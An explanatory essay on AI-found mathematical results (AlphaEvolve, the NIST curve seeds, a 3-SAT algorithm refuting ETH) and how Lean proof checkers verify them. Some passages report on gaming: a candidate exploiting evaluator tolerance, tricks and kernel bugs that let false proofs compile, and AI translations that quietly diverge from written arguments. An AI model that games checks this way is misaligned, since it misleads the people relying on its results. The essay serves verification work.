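The first product is one of the two answers. For the other, the candidate computes (q − p)/e, which equals x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ + ex₁y₁. With x₀ = 3, x₁ = 5, y₀ = 2, y₁ = 4 and e = 0.001, it gets 22.02 instead of 22. A smaller e reduces the error, so the candidate can get under any fixed tolerance on a given set of tests. The evaluator would then report a record of two multiplications for a task that needs three.

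AlphaTensor avoided this problem because its coefficients came from a fixed set of whole numbers and its table had to reach exactly zero. Users of AlphaEvolve have to write equally strict evaluators themselves. For example, if a curve must stay above zero everywhere, an evaluator that checks 1,000 points can miss a dip below zero between two of them. A better evaluator would also calculate a guaranteed lower limit for the curve between each pair of neighbouring points.

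Writing a good evaluator can take longer than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, reports that they worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide it towards valid solutions. Many of these became clear only after the experts saw the first results. This limits checking after the fact, because people can sometimes recognise a useless answer at once even though they could not have written the rule to exclude it beforehand.

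### From particular answers to general proofs

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest test of AlphaEvolve in mathematics so far. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on most of the 67 problems and improved on it in several.

Most of these problems involve finding an object, such as an arrangement of points or tiles, that is as large or as small as possible. In one problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the goal is to cover a 2025 × 2025 grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column. AlphaEvolve found an optimal arrangement. Anyone can prove that this number of tiles is enough by counting them and checking that the arrangement follows the rules, but proving that no arrangement uses fewer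 takes a separate argument.

An evaluator can also test only particular sizes, whereas mathematicians usually want a result for every size. In some cases AlphaEvolve went from answers for a few sizes to a formula for every size. Such a formula may fit every size tested and still fail at another, so it needs a proof. To get proofs, Georgiev and colleagues combined AlphaEvolve with two other DeepMind systems: Deep Think, which writes arguments in ordinary mathematical language, and AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs that a proof checker can test.

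## The origin of the curve seeds and the fast 3-SAT algorithm

In October 2026, AI models found two results that need very different checks. One explains where some numbers in a cryptographic standard came from, and anyone can confirm it by running a short program. The other is an algorithm for 3-SAT, a famous logic problem. Running the algorithm can't confirm its speed, because OpenAI's version beats trial and error only on inputs too large for any computer. Outsiders still reproduced the numbers and posted simpler proofs for the algorithm within about two days of hearing of each result.

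### Why the seeds looked suspicious

ECDSA, a widely used method for signing messages digitally, relies on equations called elliptic curves. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, gives the main US standard curves as

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

Here p is a large prime, and "mod p" means only the remainder after dividing by p counts. A rule lets you add points on the curve. A signer's private key is a whole number, and the public key is the sum of that many copies of a fixed base point. Computing the public key from the private key is easy, but as far as anyone knows, recovering the private key from the public key is impractical for nearly every value of b. Someone who knew of rare weak values could choose one and later forge signatures.

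The standard therefore has people calculate b from a seed, an arbitrary number of 160 binary digits. They put the seed through a hash function, which scrambles it so that nobody can choose a seed to produce a particular b. Anyone can repeat this step, but it doesn't show how somebody chose the seed. If one curve in a million were weak, an insider could try about a million seeds and publish one that gave a weak curve.

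Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds for a standard adopted in 2000 and did not explain them. Cook points out that the NSA put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. When a cryptographer asked the NSA's Jerry Solinas about the seeds in 2014, Solinas remembered hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but not its exact wording.

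In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty of $12,288 for the answer, which would triple if the winner gave it to charity. People, including some Anthropic employees, searched for the phrase without success.

### From a phrase to a clock

*Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ* (Antipov, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the answer in under half an hour. According to *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026), Claude guessed that the NSA's program had used one of the random number generators that came with the programming language C in the 1990s, and wrote a scanner to look for traces of them. In some seeds, every block of 32 binary digits began with a zero, which would happen by chance once in 5,810 times. This fitted lrand48, a generator whose outputs have only 31 binary digits.

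The generator stores a 48-bit number. At each step it multiplies the number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the last 48 bits. For the main curves, the NSA's program had kept only a small part of each output, so Claude used a standard technique called lattice reduction to recover the whole stored number. It could then run the generator backwards, since each stored number has exactly one predecessor, until it reached a number in the form the generator starts with. The starting values were clock times, in seconds since the beginning of 1970.

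*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) gives the recovered times and positions. The program took 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed and rejected the seed if the resulting curve was unsuitable.

| Curve | Generator started (UTC) | Published seed |
|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th candidate |
| P-521 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th |
| P-256 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd |
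| P-384 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th |
| P-224 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th |

### What rerunning the generator proves

Anthropic's team claimed the bounty on 15 October. Valsorda wrote his own version of the program in another language, confirmed the result and published his account the next day.

Coincidence can't plausibly explain the matches. The clock time has 32 binary digits and the candidate number has at most 13, so together they can produce at most about 2⁴⁵ different seeds. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, so the chance that any of those 2⁴⁵ would match a given published seed is about 1 in 2¹¹⁵, or 1 in 4 × 10³⁴. Even if Claude had tried a million different generators, the chance of matching that one seed would be about 1 in 4 × 10²⁸, and the method reproduces ten published seeds.

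The clock time and candidate number therefore serve as a certificate. Unlike the factors of 8051, they also show where the result came from, because anyone who reruns the generator sees how the NSA's program produced the seed.

The discovery also leaves much less room for a backdoor. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a hypothetical weakness by choosing among about 2⁷⁰ seeds. Valsorda supposes the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves after it. That gives about 63 million seconds times 16 curves, or roughly a billion (2³⁰) choices, far too few for Bernstein and Lange's method.

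An insider could still have set the clock on purpose to get a weak curve, if the weakness affects at least one curve in a billion. For that, the NSA would have had to know of a fairly common weakness that outside experts have missed for 25 years, which Valsorda considers implausible. I agree, but Cook's statement that the researchers showed there was no backdoor is slightly too strong.

It is still unclear why the program passed over the 876th candidate for P-256, which also met every known requirement. Valsorda's list contains 11 such omissions alongside the ten published seeds. He suggests that a bug may have rejected good curves about half the time, and he allowed for 16 curves in his estimate to account for the omissions. Nobody has explained the base points of four of the five curves in the table either.

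### 3-SAT and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem asks whether you can make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The formula consists of clauses with up to three variables each, and every clause has to hold. For example:

(x or y or z) and (not x or y or not z) and (x or not y or not z)

Three variables allow eight settings, and each clause here rules out exactly one of them. For instance, the first clause fails only if all three variables are false. Five settings remain, including the one where all three are true.

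Checking a proposed setting is easy, but n variables have 2ⁿ possible settings. Researchers had found algorithms much faster than trying them all, but these still took exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow defines it as the claim that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn).

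To refute ETH, you need an algorithm that runs in time 2^o(n), where o(n) stands for any quantity, such as √n, whose ratio to n approaches zero as n grows. With 100 variables, 2^(n/10) and 2^√n are both 2¹⁰, but with 10,000 variables they are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰⁰. For any positive c, 2^√n is smaller than 2^(cn) once n is large enough.

OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent of at most a constant times

n × (log log n) / √(log n)

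The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the constant left out, it is 1 for 65,536 variables, 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

### Counting solutions

Both OpenAI's algorithm and a separate one from Anthropic count the solutions of a formula, which is harder than checking whether one exists. An algorithm that counts can also find a solution by fixing one variable at a time. In the example above, three of the five solutions have x true, so you can set x to true, count again with y true, and continue, always choosing a value that leaves at least one solution. This adds at most one count per variable, so the running time remains 2^o(n).

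*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) cites work on how much computation tensor calculations take (tensors are the kind of table AlphaTensor had to reduce to zero) and on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. These references hint at the mathematics behind the faster counting.

The algorithm has no practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's own settings to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm stops trying every possibility. The version in the main text needs 2^(10^10) variables, and a faster version in an appendix needs an input size of at least 2^131,071. For comparison, the observable universe has fewer than 2³⁰⁰ atoms. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the methods that practical 3-SAT programs already use.

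The theoretical consequences are larger. Researchers had used ETH to argue that many other problems are hard, such as finding large groups in which every member is linked to every other in a network. Those arguments no longer work, though the problems may still be hard. The algorithm also works for clauses of any fixed length, so it refutes a stronger form of ETH about longer clauses.

P versus NP remains open, and the new algorithm doesn't speed up every problem that translates into 3-SAT. Fortnow gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, whose translation creates too many variables. If a translation turned n cities into n² variables, a running time whose exponent is a small fraction of n² could still have an exponent much larger than n.

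### Checking a speed that nobody can observe

People could test AlphaDev's sorting programs on every possible ordering and time them on real machines, but they have to rely on a proof of the 3-SAT algorithm's speed. Both companies formalized their results in Lean.

Claims about running time are awkward to formalize. Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), written less than two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. One step in a classic proof requires a computer to combine some strings of binary digits quickly. This is so obvious on paper that he didn't mention it in an earlier account of the proof, but fully formalizing the argument that a machine can do it in the required time is very complicated.

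Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. Szeider did this for OpenAI's result without judging the proof itself. He found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, and that the running time it gives, though slightly slower than the paper's, is still fast enough to refute ETH.

### From release to simpler proofs

OpenAI asked the complexity theorist Ryan Williams to lead an outside effort to understand and check its result before publication. He recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before the release.

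| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2026 | An internal Claude model finds the core of Anthropic's algorithm |
| 26 October | OpenAI announces its refutation, with a paper and a Lean proof |
| 27 October | Anthropic posts its paper and reports a Lean proof |
| By 28 October | Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali post simpler proofs |
| By the end of 2026 | Williams's group plans an online review meeting |
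| 2027 | The group plans to meet in person |

The release included a machine check of the proof, so people could accept the result before they understood it. Fortnow accepted it on 28 October, writing that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume ETH was "toast". Claude had found Anthropic's algorithm without human input, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Even so, the published paper is labelled "Human understanding: some parts".

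A simpler proof can help even someone who has checked the original. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a new proof as a graduate student in 1985, until he felt he had checked every step. When his advisor asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing". He understood the result properly only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

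Fortnow doesn't mention whether O'Donnell or Kintali used AI, so their speed is weak evidence of how quickly people can simplify such a proof unaided. Fortnow had written the week before that readers can now ask AI to get them past a difficult step, and he hoped for simpler proofs from people or from people working with AI. The clearer version of OpenAI's paper may also have helped.

The refutation was probably easier to simplify than many results because any running time of 2^o(n) refutes ETH, so O'Donnell and Kintali could accept a slower algorithm to get a simpler argument. People trying to explain the scheme with 48 multiplications can't use 49 instead, and no weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis would be enough. It also helped that complexity theorists had studied ETH for 27 years and knew exactly what a refutation had to establish.

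Bernardo Subercaseaux soon built on the work, observing that the result gives a slightly faster way for an ordinary computer to simulate one that can guess, though he may have needed only the theorem and not the idea behind it. A 21 November post on a general blog, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026), is better evidence that the idea is spreading, because it outlines the argument. Siggy has a doctorate in physics and worked from a graduate-level account.

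## How proof checkers verify mathematics written by AI

The new 3-SAT algorithms came with formal proofs, which spell out every step in a language a computer can check. Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that Lean's shared library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors.

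Writing formal proofs by hand is slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof is 13 million lines long, far more than anyone will read, so its value depends on how much people can trust the checker.

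### Two one-line proofs

Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, gives a complete Lean proof that fits on one line:

```
theorem demo_honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The statement stands between the colon and the := sign, and the proof comes after it. The proof, rfl, claims that both sides are the same once you work them out. Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 and a function S that adds 1, so 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules define addition: n + 0 = n, and n + S(m) = S(n + m). Applying them gives

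2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4.

If you change the 4 to a 5, the two sides differ and Lean rejects the proof.

A proof can also cover infinitely many cases:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Here p and q can be any two statements, and h is a proof of "p and q". Such a proof is a pair in which h.1 proves p and h.2 proves q. The theorem needs a proof of "q and p", so the author puts the two parts in the opposite order. Lean checks that each part proves the statement needed in that position. It would reject ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, because h.1 proves p where the theorem needs a proof of q.

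The kernel is the small part of Lean that does this checking. Longer proofs rarely include every step and instead use commands called tactics, which search for a proof or carry out routine algebra. The elaborator, a much larger part of Lean, runs the tactics and fills in missing details to produce an explicit proof, which the kernel then checks.

Neither the elaborator nor the author has to be reliable, because a mistake by either produces a bad proof that the kernel should reject. The kernel applies the same fixed rules to every step, so if the rules are sound and the kernel follows them, a proof with a billion steps is as trustworthy as one with ten.

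### What people still have to trust

Any Lean file can add an axiom, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Most of Mathlib needs only three standard axioms, but a careless or dishonest author could add a false one. An author can also write "sorry", a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile with a warning. The command #print axioms shows whether a theorem depends on an added axiom or on "sorry".

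Sonny made six other tiny files that all compile. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and the sixth contains the claim that 1 is a prime number.

| Trick | Files | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an axiom or leaving a placeholder | 2 | Listing the axioms |
| Telling Lean to skip the kernel | 1 | Checking the finished proof again |
| Changing a definition or the type of a number | 3 | Reading the statement and its definitions |

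People also rely on the kernel's code, the compiler that turns it into a running program, and the hardware. Hardware faults are the least concerning of these, because a fault would have to recur on another machine to go undetected in a second check.

Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, considers whether Lean's logic is safe for mathematicians used to set theory. Lean uses a type theory, in which every object has a type and a paradoxical definition is a grammatical error. Hales cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translated standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and translated a close variant of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that variant would therefore also be a contradiction in the extended set theory. Hales says this gives "some reassurance". The translations support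 the logic, but a program can still implement a sound logic incorrectly.

### Buzzard's four questions

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his Lean blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises the questions and the tools Buzzard recommends for the last two.

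| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | Someone who knows Lean reads it |
| Does the code compile? | Run Lean on a large enough computer |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | Run comparator |
| Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? | Run comparator in its "paranoid" mode |

Compiling a proof can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, since unknown code could in theory delete his files. His computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for anything until he saw the code compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

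To use comparator, you supply a trusted file that contains the statement without a proof. Comparator checks that the AI's code proves exactly this statement, with the same definitions and only the axioms you allow. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends it for any proof that may be malicious, meaning written to mislead. The manual treats all unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious.

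*The Footprint Moved* reports similar checks that the website Artificial Wasteland ran on 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, although two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. But 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved, all of them in the English descriptions, which kernels do not check. The sample is small and comes from one site.

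### When the statement is wrong

A wrong definition can make a famous problem trivial. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Suppose an AI defines primes and states the conjecture like this:

```
def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  1 < n ∧ ∀ d, 1 < d → d < n → ¬ n ∣ d

theorem twin_primes :
  ∀ N, ∃ p, N < p ∧ IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime (p + 2)
```

The theorem correctly states that for every N there is a larger p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. In the definition of prime, the AI should have written that no d between 1 and n divides n, but it wrote "n ∣ d" (n divides d) instead of "d ∣ n". A number can't divide a smaller positive number, so every n above 1 counts as prime, including 4. Setting p = N + 2 then completes the proof in a few lines.

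Every kernel would accept this proof because it is valid, even though the statement it proves is worthless. Comparator would catch the problem if the trusted file used Mathlib's definition of a prime, but not if that file contained the same mistake.

Buzzard gives an example of a mistake that does less harm. His formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will compile the statement, but should never accept a proof of it.

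Someone who knows Lean can spot that mistake in seconds, but some statements depend on far more code. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacked. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most complicated definitions. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct.

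His reasoning is right for one kind of mistake. If a mistake had left a group off the list, the statement would be false and Axiom's system couldn't have proved it. But a mistake that made the list too broad would make the theorem easier to prove, as in the twin prime example.

Experts can also miss oddities in short statements. Mathlib's one-line version of the Riemann hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines the effect of removing either exclusion. Without the exclusion of negative even numbers, the statement is false, since the function is zero at −2.

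The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib's definition happens to give about −0.977 at 1. The first version of the statement didn't exclude 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger that it would have been trivially false if that value had been 0.

### Bugs in the kernel

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with AI's help, that the Collatz conjecture is false. According to the conjecture, you always reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The file contained no placeholders. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in a different programming language.

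De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel was missing a check. Lean users can define objects that contain lists of similar objects, such as a tree whose branches are smaller trees. The kernel first rewrites such a definition in a simpler form. If the definition had a parameter that the objects never used, the rewriting removed it and the kernel never checked it. The Collatz file contained an invalid expression in such a parameter and used it to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Kiran Gopinathan isolated the bug on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of his report.

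Nanoda did examine the parameter, but it had a different bug that let the hidden expression through. Bailey's project had fixed the bug about a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the file. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubted the value of a second checker in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He compared it to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either, and wrote that he knew of no case where a second checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

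Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The search found more programming mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them. None came from proofs that people had relied on, but they still show that a second checker can help.

A second proof checker helps more against honest mistakes than against an AI that searches for anything both programs will accept. An honest mistake is unlikely to get past both programs if their bugs are unrelated. A deliberate search is more likely to find something that does, just as a search for algorithms can find flaws in its evaluator. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, says in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he hasn't yet seen an AI try to exploit Lean's bugs unless somebody asked it to.

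Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead people. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a tiny, meaningless proof of the theorem with the blue check marks that Lean displays beside a finished proof. Ilunga's team found the cause while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The fault was in Lean's function for extracting part of a text, rather than in the kernel's logic. The function went wrong when given an extremely large position in the text.

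### Kernels that come with a proof

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, October 2026) announced a command called lake check. It exports a finished proof and checks it again in a sandbox, away from the rest of Lean. In "paranoid" mode it runs four additional kernels. By December the Lean Kernel Arena, a collection of programs that check Lean proofs, had 36 entries.

One of the four additional kernels is Breitner's con-leche, which comes with a proof that it is sound. Breitner first planned a program that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran, much as a certifying algorithm returns evidence with each answer. That version could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the bookkeeping made it too slow. Con-leche instead relies on one proof that covers everything it will ever check. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

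The proof shows that if con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, you can interpret them all as true statements about sets. A contradiction can't be true, so con-leche can't accept one. This reasoning assumes that the set theory is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. Breitner had to make an assumption of this kind because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Most mathematicians already trust that set theory is consistent.

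The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have caused it to accept a faulty proof. As with any other theorem, people also have to read the statement about con-leche and agree that it describes what a sound checker should do.

Con-leche's proof doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same checking method. A compiler bug would have to affect Lean and Rust in the same way to make both versions accept an invalid proof.

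Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. People used it to help check the Riemann proof when it appeared in November. But one Lean project already has over 50 million lines, and some people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. De Moura says the current way of running extra kernels can't handle projects that large.

### A valid Lean proof beside a wrong written one

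Many formal proofs now begin as written proofs that an AI translates into Lean. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that a written proof can be wrong even when Lean accepts its translation.

The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A wrong proof of this true statement factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither (x − 1)² nor x + 1 is negative when x is at least −1. When a user asked ChatGPT to write the wrong argument in Lean, it found the correct factors and returned a valid proof. Lean's acceptance therefore showed that the theorem was true, but not whether the written argument was correct.

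This happens because the AI keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process compares the code with the original argument. If a written step is wrong, the AI has to depart from it to get the code accepted.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a much more important proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, and released both a written proof and a Lean proof. One step in each proof bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives using the size of another function F and its derivatives. The written proof needs m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest result in the Lean proof needs m + 5, so the Lean result is weaker. In a later step about pressure, the two proofs use different arguments and reach different bounds.

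Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. The Lean proof reaches its conclusion with the weaker estimate, so the mismatch is no reason to doubt the theorem. But anyone who wants to use the sharper estimate elsewhere has to check the written argument for it.

They also argue that no AI can translate every mathematical text faithfully. A text might refer to the smallest number with some property when no such number exists. For example, there is no smallest natural number that isn't the sum of two natural numbers, since every n equals n + 0. Lean's standard function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so if an AI uses it in the translation, Lean accepts theorems about a number that doesn't exist. In general, deciding whether such a number exists is even harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve.

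The argument is correct but is of limited importance in practice. It concerns all possible texts, and human translators have no general method either. A careful author who refers to a smallest number normally shows that one exists.

Practical failures may matter more. In spring 2026 Meta reported that AI had translated large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and Hales lists the project among the year's milestones. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. Meta reported that its system had formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but a user who went through it put the accurate share at 0%. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

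A wrong definition in a shared library can spoil everything that people later build on it. This is one reason to be cautious about calls to formalize all of mathematics as fast as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the goal but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

Software can catch some bad translations. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that splits a written proof into small steps and translates suspicious ones into Lean. A language model then scores how well each translation preserves the assumptions and conclusion, and the program uses Lean's result only if the score is high enough. On 350 competition problems, the program correctly found the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, 81.43% of the time. This is far less reliable than a kernel, but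 better than the 72.29% achieved by a language model checking the proofs directly.

The risk is lower when mathematicians formalize their own work, because an author knows what the theorem is supposed to mean and can more easily notice if the Lean statement means something else. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how Taylor used AI to verify his own papers and gives instructions for others.

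### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by its AI. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) reports that the AI worked for an average of three hours on each result. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code.

Some of that code proves less than the manuscript claims. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the main result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean code is only the manuscript's Corollary 5.4, though Buzzard still considers that impressive. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem.

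OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. Lean's kernel would not have accepted a proof that depended on the wrong sign. But if the theorem was true anyway, an AI translating the proof might have corrected the sign in Lean and left the mistake in the manuscript. Three withdrawals among roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code is a small number, but others may contain errors that nobody has noticed.

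Benjamin Friedman, who wrote the essay Proofs and Prompts, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. Trusting Lean differs from trusting an expert because anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the check. But someone has to do so, and when Buzzard wrote his post in November, nobody had yet systematically checked OpenAI's proofs against his four questions, though he had no reason to expect them to fail.

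## Proofs accepted before they were understood, from four colours to Riemann

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. Nobody could check the computer's part by hand, so mathematicians had to decide whether to accept a proof they couldn't read in full. They have faced the same decision several times since, most recently with the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

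### The four-colour theorem

People can follow the strategy of the four-colour proof without a computer. Suppose some maps need a fifth colour, and take one with as few countries as possible. If a country on it had only three neighbours, you could merge it into one of them, colour the smaller map with four colours, and then restore the country in a colour its neighbours don't use. The map wouldn't need a fifth colour, so it can't contain such a country. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if an argument like this rules it out.

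A country with four neighbours is also reducible. Suppose the neighbours are red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around it. You can mark the red neighbour and every country reachable from it by stepping only through red and green ones. If the green neighbour isn't marked, swapping red and green throughout the marked area frees red for the country in the middle. If it is marked, a chain of red and green countries separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so you can free blue instead by swapping blue and yellow in the blue neighbour and every country reachable from it through blue and yellow ones.

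Alfred Kempe published this argument in 1879, together with a similar one for five neighbours, as a proof of the whole theorem. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood noticed that the argument for five neighbours fails. Heawood used Kempe's idea in a one-page proof that five colours are always enough.

If exactly three countries meet at every corner of a map, counting the sea around it as a country, at least one country must have five neighbours or fewer. To prove this, each country is given a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours. The charges add up to 12, so at least one country must have a positive charge, which means it has fewer than six neighbours.

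Appel and Haken looked for larger reducible arrangements that could replace the single country with five neighbours. They wrote rules for moving charge between countries without changing the total of 12. They showed that if a map contained none of the arrangements on their list, no country would end up with a positive charge, which is impossible. Every map must therefore contain at least one of the arrangements. They used over a thousand hours of computer time to confirm that all of the arrangements, nearly 1,500 in the published version, are reducible.

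The part that people were supposed to check by hand was also long, with over 400 pages of diagrams on microfiche. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the proof, soon gave up, and made their own. Their 1997 version follows the same strategy with 633 arrangements and 32 rules for moving charge, down from over 300 in the original. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a formal proof in the proof checker Coq that covered both the reasoning and the computation.

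After Gonthier's work, the theorem was more secure than most results in mathematics journals, but a computer still had to check the 633 arrangements. A reader can learn why the strategy works and check a few arrangements herself, but she won't find a short explanation of why four colours are enough, though there is one for five.

### Sphere packing and Pythagorean triples

Johannes Kepler claimed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space, which is what a greengrocer's pile of oranges achieves. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with important contributions from his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* asked a dozen referees to check it. After four years they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but couldn't verify all the computer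 calculations.

The journal published the proof in 2005. By then Hales had begun the formal proof, which his team finished in 2014. To prepare for it, he reorganised the argument and wrote a book-length guide, so formalising the proof also made it easier for people to read. But the argument still needs a computer to confirm thousands of inequalities. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska solved the related problem in eight dimensions with a proof of about 20 pages, but her method doesn't carry over to three.

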